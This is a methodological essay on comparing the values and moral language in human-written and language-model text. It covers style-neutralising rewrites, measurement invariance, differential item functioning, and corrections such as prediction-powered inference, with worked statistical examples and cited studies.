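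The same worry applies to research on moral reasoning. Kasat, Singh and colleagues ask in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* whether models reason morally or only sound as if they do. They used a language-model rater to sort more than 600 responses from 13 models by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which rank moral reasoning by the kind of reason given. Rewriting could help test such ratings. If the rater places a response a stage lower after "universal ethical principles" is replaced with "rules that should hold for everyone", it was responding to vocabulary.

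The opposing case starts from what the wording tells a reader. Consider these two sentences:

- "What they did to her was disgusting."
- "Their treatment of her raises ethical concerns."

A neutral rewriter could turn both into "The writer considers their treatment of her wrong". This keeps the stance but hides that the first writer condemned the act while the second nearly avoided judging it. It also loses the sanctity concern that "disgusting" suggests. The loss is even plainer in a study of sentiment, where emotional tone is what's being measured. In *DSIPA*'s examples, "Service was terribly slow" gets a 72% probability of negative sentiment, while "It felt a bit underwhelming" gets 18% negative and 70% neutral. A rewriter that replaces the first kind of wording with the second removes the complaint's sentiment, even if the reader still learns that the customer was unhappy.

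Whether and how to rewrite both corpora depends on the construct being measured. Neutral rewriting is defensible for identifying which policy a text supports or which reasons it gives. It is a poor choice for measuring how positive a text is or how strongly it condemns something, where a plain conversational style that keeps the strength of each judgement would be safer. Any free rewriting is hard to defend for counts of moral words, because the rewriter chooses the words that the dictionary counts.

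### Checking the rewritten texts

The most important check is whether the rewrites mean the same as the originals. Software can compare the embeddings of the two texts, but high similarity is weak evidence of this. In *Secret Keepers*, three-quarters of the similarity scores were above 0.94, yet one of the paper's examples shows clear changes in meaning. A student had written that it had been raining for ten days, and even the prompt for better grammar changed this to "the past few days". The rephrasing prompt replaced the student's admission of not studying "like I should have" with "Unfortunately". This turned an obligation into bad luck, a change that matters in a study of moral language.

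Human readers can catch changes the rewriter makes to a text's stance, reasons or strength of feeling. One group labels the originals for these features and another labels the rewrites, without learning the source or seeing the other version. If the average labels change differently for human and model texts, the rewriter has treated the sources unequally. A third group can compare each original with its rewrite to find small omissions, though these readers will often recognize the original by its typos. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because a rewriter that preserves the stance of 95% of all texts could preserve it in 99% of the model texts and 91% of the human ones.

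Rewriting in both directions helps to separate style from content. The researcher produces a human-like and a model-like version of every text, which gives four groups. The ratings in this example are invented:

| | Human-like style | Model-like style |
|---|---|---|
| Human content | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Model content | 5.2 | 6.0 |

The usual comparison, of human content in human style with model content in model style, gives a gap of 1.0, of which style accounts for 0.8 and content for 0.2. Results like these for Aharoni and colleagues' passages would support the reply, while a large content effect would support the view that readers valued GPT-4's reasons. Every text should go through the rewriter once, even if it already has the target style. Otherwise two of the groups contain originals, and the comparison mixes the effect of style with the effect of rewriting.

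Style and content may also interact. If the model-like style adds 0.8 to the score of human content but only 0.2 to that of model content, no single number describes the effect of style, and the researcher should report the effect separately for each group.

Using several rewriters shows whether the result depends on which model does the rewriting. Sourati and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 preserved meaning best and Llama 2 worst. Rewrites by Gemini and GPT-3.5 also made classifiers mistake women for men more often than the reverse, while Llama 2's caused both errors about equally. At least one rewriter should come from a company whose models wrote none of the texts. If the gap changes sign from one rewriter to another, the researcher can report only a range. Agreement among rewriters is more encouraging, but models trained on similar data could share a bias.

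A last check is to train a new classifier to predict the source of the rewritten texts and test it on texts it hasn't seen. If a classifier trained on the originals was nearly perfect and the new one is close to guessing, the rewriting has removed most of the differences the classifier could use. A rewrite can look thorough and still leave the source easy to predict, as *DSIPA*'s figures after round-trip translation suggest.

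Failing this test doesn't prove that style remains, because content can also reveal the source. In the humanized answers that Garcia and colleagues studied, words such as "save", "sacrificing" and "killing" still pointed to the model, probably because it wrote more about costs and benefits. Researchers studying values would want to keep that difference. The test is more informative if the classifier uses only features that the researcher has already decided are style, such as sentence length, passives and participial clauses.

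A classifier may fail to identify the source of the rewritten texts because it is too weak or has too few examples, even when differences remain that affect the scores. If the sources really were indistinguishable, every scoring tool would give them the same average. A researcher who keeps rewriting until nothing predicts the source will therefore find no difference in values, even if the original texts had one.

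## Testing and correcting for unequal measurement across sources

Length matching and rewriting change the texts, but researchers can instead measure how a tool's errors differ between human and model text and subtract the difference. The ideas behind this come from psychometrics, the study of measuring psychological traits with tests and questionnaires, and from recent statistical work on combining a few human labels with many machine labels.

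### Loadings, intercepts and levels of invariance

Psychometricians rarely rely on a single question. To measure how much people care about fairness, they ask several questions, or items, and assume that one underlying trait influences all the answers. The factor model for each item is

item score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The loading is how much an item's score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept is the item's expected score when the construct is at zero, and zero is often defined as the construct's average. With texts, an item can be a dictionary category, such as words for fairness virtues, or a rubric question, such as "Does the text say that someone got less than they deserved?"

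Psychometricians distinguish three levels of measurement invariance:

| Level | What must be the same for both sources | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure the construct | Only the general structure |
| Metric | The items and their loadings | How the construct relates to other things, such as topic |
| Scalar | The items, loadings and intercepts | Average levels of the construct |

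A source gap is a difference between averages, so measuring it requires scalar invariance. Suppose a rubric question has a loading of 2 in both sources, but an intercept of 1 in human text and 2 in model text, because models often add a stock phrase about treating everyone fairly. A human text and a model text with the same construct level of 3 will score 7 and 8. Metric invariance holds because the loadings are equal, but the comparison of averages is still wrong by one point.

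Researchers test for invariance by fitting the factor model several times. They first let the parameters differ between groups, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts as well. If the fit becomes clearly worse at one step, that level of invariance does not hold. A significance test can judge whether the fit is worse, but in large samples it rejects invariance over trivial differences, so many researchers use rules of thumb for how far a fit index may fall.

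Surveys of human values often fail the scalar test. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) tested three questions about equality, understanding others and caring for nature in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*. They divided data from 173,071 people into 90 groups, one for each of 15 European countries in each of six survey rounds. The standard test justified comparing averages for only 37 groups. A more lenient test, which allows small differences in loadings and intercepts, raised the number to 73. If people in neighbouring countries don't always answer three value questions in comparable ways, a tool may well not measure forum comments and chatbot answers in the same way either.

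Researchers sometimes settle for partial invariance, in which at least two items have equal loadings and intercepts across groups. Those items then anchor the comparison, but it is hard to tell which items are invariant.

### Differential item functioning

Another approach looks for individual items that work differently between groups. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* gives the example of a question about carrying heavy objects. The question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if men and women with the same overall physical functioning answer it differently.

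A common test for differential item functioning (DIF) uses logistic regression to predict the answer to one item from the total score, the group, and the interaction between the two. A group effect means that the item is easier or harder for one group at every level of the trait (uniform DIF). An interaction means that the difference between groups varies with the trait level (nonuniform DIF). For texts, the group is the source. If model texts mention "respect" more often than human texts with the same total moral score, that item shows DIF.

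DIF doesn't prove that an item is faulty. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test questions in English and mathematics. Many of the predictive words came from minor topics that the test was meant to cover. Similarly, a model that uses more care words than its total moral score would predict may really emphasize care more. Treating the five moral foundations as items of one scale is therefore risky, because the theory expects writers to differ in which foundations they stress. Several rubric questions about the same foundation are better suited to DIF testing.

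Scoring text with a dictionary can also violate the factor model's usual assumption that the items' errors are independent. The eMFD gives each word five weights, so one unusual word changes all five foundation scores at once.

A larger problem is that both methods compare items only with one another. Suppose a rubric has ten equally good yes-or-no questions, and polished wording makes a rater answer yes to each of them more often. The total rises along with the items, so no single item looks out of place. The factor model can miss the same kind of shift. If every intercept shifts in proportion to its loading, the data look the same as if model texts really had more of the construct. Style could well affect a whole rubric in this way. Detecting such a shift requires evidence from outside the tool, usually human judgement.

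### A regression test with blind labels

The researcher draws a random sample of texts from each source, shuffles them together and has people label them by blind annotation, after removing bylines and other explicit signs of the source. The same people should label both sources. Otherwise a strict group of annotators could make one source look different. The researcher then fits

tool's score = baseline + *p* × label + *q* × source + *r* × label × source

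where source is again 1 for model text and 0 for human text. With yes-or-no labels and tool outputs, the coefficients translate directly into error rates. The baseline is the false-alarm rate in human text, and *p* is the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate there. The coefficient *q* is the extra false-alarm rate in model text. The interaction *r* shows whether the tool separates moral from non-moral texts better or worse when a model wrote them.

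In these invented cases, the tool has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 in human text:

| Hit and false-alarm rates in model text | *q* | *r* | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.10 | 0 | 0 | The tool treats both sources alike |
| 0.90 and 0.20 | +0.10 | 0 | It flags more model texts, moral or not |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 | It makes extra false alarms only |
| 0.65 and 0.10 | 0 | −0.15 | It misses more of the moral model texts |

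The second row is the tool that produced a ten-point gap in the earlier example, where there was no real difference. The last row shows why testing *q* alone isn't enough.

If the labels are ratings, *q* is the source effect for a text rated zero, which may be a rating few texts receive. Subtracting the average rating from every label first makes *q* the source effect for a text with the average rating.

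Even 200 labelled texts per source may be too few to detect a difference in hit rates. If 30% of them are moral, each hit rate rests on only 60 texts. A difference between hit rates of 0.80 and 0.90 would then have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the test could easily miss it. The false-alarm rates rest on 140 texts each, and a difference between 0.10 and 0.20 would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

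Noisy human ratings can also produce a source effect when the tool is perfect. Suppose model texts are one point more positive than human texts and the tool measures this exactly, but the annotators' ratings contain enough random error that their reliability within each source is 0.6. Regression then gives the ratings too little weight, and the source coefficient picks up the remaining 0.4 points of the real difference, which a researcher could mistake for bias. Averaging several annotators' ratings reduces the problem. Averaging the tool's score minus the human rating within each source also helps, because random errors in the ratings cancel out.

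Zhong and colleagues nearly had the data for this kind of test. Blind raters and e-rater scored their model essays, and they also had 200 human essays, written in 2021 on the same two prompts, which they used to train detectors. If the same raters and e-rater had scored those 200 essays too, the results would have shown directly whether e-rater's scores were higher than the raters' only for model text.

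### Related tests on questionnaires, raters and detectors

No published study appears to have tested a sentiment, moral or stance classifier for measurement invariance across human and model text. The closest work concerns other kinds of measurement.

Several studies give language models personality questionnaires. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparing human and model scores is valid only if the questionnaire is invariant, and shows that a personality test fails this condition. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Dorner and colleagues in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 scale points. The models' answers to related questions were often consistent even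 though the human factor model fitted them badly. Consistency among the items in a moral rubric is therefore weak evidence that the rubric works equally well on human and model text.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) compares nine language models with human annotators on ten rubric items about hate speech. It uses a Rasch model, which estimates how severe each rater is and how hard each item is to endorse. Of the 90 combinations of language model and item, 30 departed significantly from the severity expected of that language model. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce four or five. The language models seemed to read the most severe items more literally than people did, but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly. Correcting only for a rater's general strictness would therefore miss much of the disagreement.

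The same paper tests for differential rater functioning, a change in a rater's severity between conditions. Reversing the order of the questions made most of the models less likely to rate a comment as hateful. Using the source of the text as the condition would make the method a test of source-sensitive rating.

In *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared human and model text, but with detectors, which are supposed to react to the source. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of test questions and the ability of test-takers from their right and wrong answers. The study treated the texts as questions and 14 detectors as test-takers. The 16,000 human texts were paper abstracts, stories, news articles and Yelp reviews. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models each continued a quarter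 of the human texts from their first 30 words, producing another 16,000 texts.

The researchers estimated how difficult each text was and how well it separated strong detectors from weak ones, then tested which properties of the texts predicted these estimates. They report Wilks' lambda, which runs from 0 to 1, with lower values for stronger effects:

| Property of the text | Wilks' lambda |
|---|---|
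| Human or machine source | 0.372 |
| Combination of domain and source | 0.832 |
| Domain, such as news or reviews | 0.890 |
| Length group | 0.970 |

Source had by far the strongest effect, and length had very little. But the design probably exaggerates the effect of source. An answer counted as right if the detector named the true source, so a detector that labels almost everything machine-written gets the machine texts right and the human texts wrong. RoBERTa-Large did almost exactly this. Its published accuracy of 0.505 and F1 of 0.665 imply that it labelled about 98% of the machine texts and 97% of the human texts as machine-written. This kind of bias makes human and machine texts look like different kinds of test question, even when the detector can't tell them apart.

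The difference between human and machine texts again varied by genre, so an invariance test has to cover the genre under study.

### Correcting the average with a labelled sample

If the tool's errors do differ by source, the blind labels can correct the comparison. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the tool's average over all the texts and subtract its average error on the labelled ones:

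corrected average = tool's average on the unlabelled texts − average of (tool's score − human label) on the labelled texts

The method makes no assumption about why the tool makes mistakes. It does require the labelled texts to be a random sample of the same population as the rest. Labelling only the clearest cases, or only the short texts, breaks that condition. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ number of labelled texts + variance of the tool's scores ÷ number of unlabelled texts)

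Suppose a tool labels 40% of human texts and 55% of model texts as moral, a gap of 15 points. A researcher has people label 200 texts from each source and finds that the tool's figure is 2 points too high for human text and 10 points too high for model text.

| | Human text | Model text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's share of moral texts | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Average error | +2 | +10 | 8 points |
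| Corrected share | 38% | 45% | 7 points |

The researcher has to correct each source separately. Pooling the 400 labels would give an average error of 6 points, and subtracting 6 from both shares would leave in place the part of the gap caused by measurement error.

The corrected gap is also uncertain. For one text, the error is +1 if the tool wrongly flags it, −1 if the tool misses it and 0 otherwise. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 0.45 in each source, which means that the tool is wrong about roughly one text in five. The margin that the correction adds to the gap is

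1.96 × √(0.45² ÷ 200 + 0.45² ÷ 200) = 0.088

or about 9 points. With 5,000 unlabelled texts per source, the remaining sampling error barely changes this. The corrected gap is 7 points, with an interval from about −2 to 16, so the true gap may be zero.

The interval also contains the original 15 points. The 8-point difference in errors has the same margin of 9, so the sample is too small to establish that the tool treats the sources differently. A researcher who tested for source bias and found no significant effect would be wrong to conclude that the uncorrected gap is safe to report.

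The tool reduces the margin of error only slightly here. Without it, comparing the 200 human labels from each source would give a margin of about 9.6 points. A tool that was wrong about only one text in ten would reduce the margin to about 6 points, so the interval would exclude zero if the estimate stayed at 7. With the original tool, about 650 human labels per source would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points.

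A poor tool can make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) adapts the method to the tool's accuracy, in effect giving the tool's scores less weight when they predict the labels badly.

The original method also assumes that the tool hasn't learned from the labelled texts. If a researcher keeps adjusting a rater's prompt until the rater agrees with the 200 labels, it will make smaller errors on those texts than elsewhere, and the correction will be too weak. The simplest solution is to use separate labels for adjusting the prompt. For classifiers trained on the labels themselves, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a method that trains on some of the labels and measures errors on the others, then repeats this with different splits until every label has been used for both.

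### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a closely related method for social scientists who use labels in a regression. The researcher decides in advance how likely each text is to go to the annotators. A model then predicts the human label from the tool's output and any other useful information, such as the source and the length of the text. Each text gets a corrected score:

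- for an unlabelled text, the prediction
- for a labelled text, prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of selection

If annotators label 200 of 5,000 texts, the probability of selection is 0.04, so each labelled text's error counts 25 times, once for itself and 24 times for unlabelled texts. A text with a prediction of 1 and a human label of 0 gets a corrected score of −24. This score is meaningless for a single text, but the errors average out across the corpus. Regressing the corrected scores on source gives the corrected gap between sources. When every text in a source has the same chance of selection, this gap is essentially the same as the prediction-powered estimate.

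Texts don't need equal chances of being selected for annotation. A researcher who suspects that two-sided answers cause most of the errors can send more of them to the annotators, as long as every text has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Egami and colleagues divide the texts into groups and predict the labels in each group with a model fitted to the other groups, so that a text's own label doesn't affect its prediction.

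They show why a tool with high overall accuracy may still need correcting. In a simulation with a 90% accurate tool, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also used a language model to estimate how common different labels were in existing datasets of about 500 texts each, and corrected the estimates with 100 human labels. "Typical error" in the table is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation. All columns except accuracy are in percentage points.

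| Task | Tool's accuracy | Bias without correction | Bias after correction | Typical error, labels alone | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Power relations | 61% | 26.6 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.8 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The correction removed nearly all the bias, even for tools that were little better than guessing. The corrected estimates were only slightly more precise than estimates from the labels alone, and the two weakest tools added almost no precision. None of these tasks compared human with model text, but the method's guarantee depends on how the researcher selects texts for labelling, and the researcher can select them in the same way from both sources.

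Egami and colleagues designed the method for corpora that are complete before labelling starts. If researchers label answers from one version of a chatbot and later add answers from the next version, the old correction may no longer apply, so they need to label some of the new answers too.

### How many labels reveal a rater's bias

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) asked how many human-scored essays it takes to detect that a language-model rater is too strict or too lenient. Five open models scored essays from three collections, with a short prompt and a detailed one. For each combination of model, prompt and scored trait, the researchers started with five essays and added five at a time until the 95% interval for the average error excluded zero.

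| Collection | What the models scored | Median number of essays | 90th percentile | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Overall quality | 10 | 176 | 1,460 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits, including grammar | 5 | 5 | 85 |
| DREsS | Three traits, including content | 5 | 176 | 650 |

In two of the DREsS cases, the interval never excluded zero. The number of essays needed to detect a bias depended mostly on its size. Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar in ELLIPSE about one point too low on a five-point scale, and five essays were enough to detect this. With the detailed prompt, its average error on ASAP 2.0 was only −0.05 on a six-point scale, and detecting it took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other.

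The smallest numbers are probably too optimistic. Checking the interval after every five essays and stopping the first time it excludes zero makes a chance result more likely. The researchers also computed the interval by repeatedly sampling from the essays they had. If all five errors are negative, every such sample has a negative average, so the interval must exclude zero. An unbiased rater whose errors are equally likely to be positive or negative would err in the same direction on all five essays about 6% of the time.

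Detecting a bias also takes far fewer labels than measuring it well enough to correct it. If the errors on individual essays have a standard deviation of 0.7, five labeled essays are enough to estimate the average error only to within about 0.6 points at best. A study of values needs the difference between two biases, and estimating that with the same margin of error takes about twice as many labels per source, or four times as many in total.

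The study also shows that a correction depends heavily on the rater's prompt. With the short prompt, the same Llama model's average error on ASAP 2.0 was −0.39 instead of −0.05. Researchers who change a rater's prompt can keep their human labels, but they have to rerun the rater on the labelled texts and recalculate the correction.

### Annotators may be biased too

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. The main objection is that annotators read the same polished sentences as the tool and may react to them in the same way. They may also guess that a chatbot wrote a text and judge it differently for that reason. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate human labels. If annotators have a bias towards one source, the correction replaces the tool's bias with theirs:

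corrected gap = true gap + annotators' own source bias

In the worked example, if polished wording leads annotators to wrongly label an extra 4% of model texts as moral, only 3 of the remaining 7 percentage points reflect a real difference.

The objection doesn't apply to studies of how readers judge the texts they encounter if the annotators resemble those readers, because reactions to style are part of what those studies measure.

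Human scores can correlate more strongly with surface features than a model's scores do. On ASAP 2.0, Kucia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and essay length, compared with 0.47 for Llama 3.1 70B. On ELLIPSE, the model's correlation was higher, at 0.33 compared with 0.18 for people. Longer essays may be better, so the 0.71 correlation doesn't prove human bias. But if bias explains part of it, correcting the model's scores to match the human ones would add that bias to the results.

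Hiding the source from annotators helps only if they can't infer it. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) concludes that people generally struggle to tell human from model text. However, readers in both moral Turing tests did better than chance, and those in one test agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI. Chatbot answers and forum comments also differ more obviously than the matched texts in many detection studies.

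Researchers can ask annotators to guess the source of each text, preferably after they have finished all their labels, because the question would make them look for signs of a machine. If several annotators label each text, researchers can check whether those who guessed "machine" labelled the same text differently from those who guessed "human". This comparison should allow for some annotators being stricter than others. Comparing texts guessed to be human with texts guessed to be machine-written isn't informative, because the texts themselves differ.

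Even then, the direction of cause is unclear. An annotator may conclude that a chatbot wrote a text because it seems preachy. Adjusting the annotator's labels for that guess could then remove some of the moral content the study is meant to measure. Assigning source labels at random, as Haverals and Martin did when they swapped the labels on literary passages, gives cleaner evidence about the effect of believing that a machine wrote something.

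**Using matched rewrites.** Annotators can label the same content in a human-like and a model-like style, with each person seeing only one version. If they label 40% of the texts moral in the human-like style and 46% in the model-like style, the change in style adds 6 percentage points. Running the tool on the same pairs shows how much of its style bias the annotators share. If the tool's share rises by 12 points, correcting it with human labels would remove about half of the style effect and leave the half that annotators share.

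Human readers still need to check the rewrites, but their general impression of a text is less likely to influence them when they judge whether two versions make the same claims than when they rate how moral a text is.

The corrected gap may depend on who labels the texts, so researchers can calculate it separately for each group of annotators. People who use chatbots every day may recognize model text more readily than people who don't, and second-language readers may hear formal wording differently from native speakers. Annotators' political views could affect which appeals to fairness or loyalty they notice. All groups should label the same texts, because with separate samples of 200, differences between groups would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

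If one group of readers finds a gap of 12 points and another finds 2, the result depends on who is reading, and an average of the two would hide that. If the groups agree, the gap is less likely to come from the habits of any single group. Agreement can't rule out a bias that all readers share, such as a tendency to mistake fluent, courteous prose for kindness. Matched rewrites can detect such a bias because they compare readers' reactions to two versions of a text instead of comparing groups of readers.
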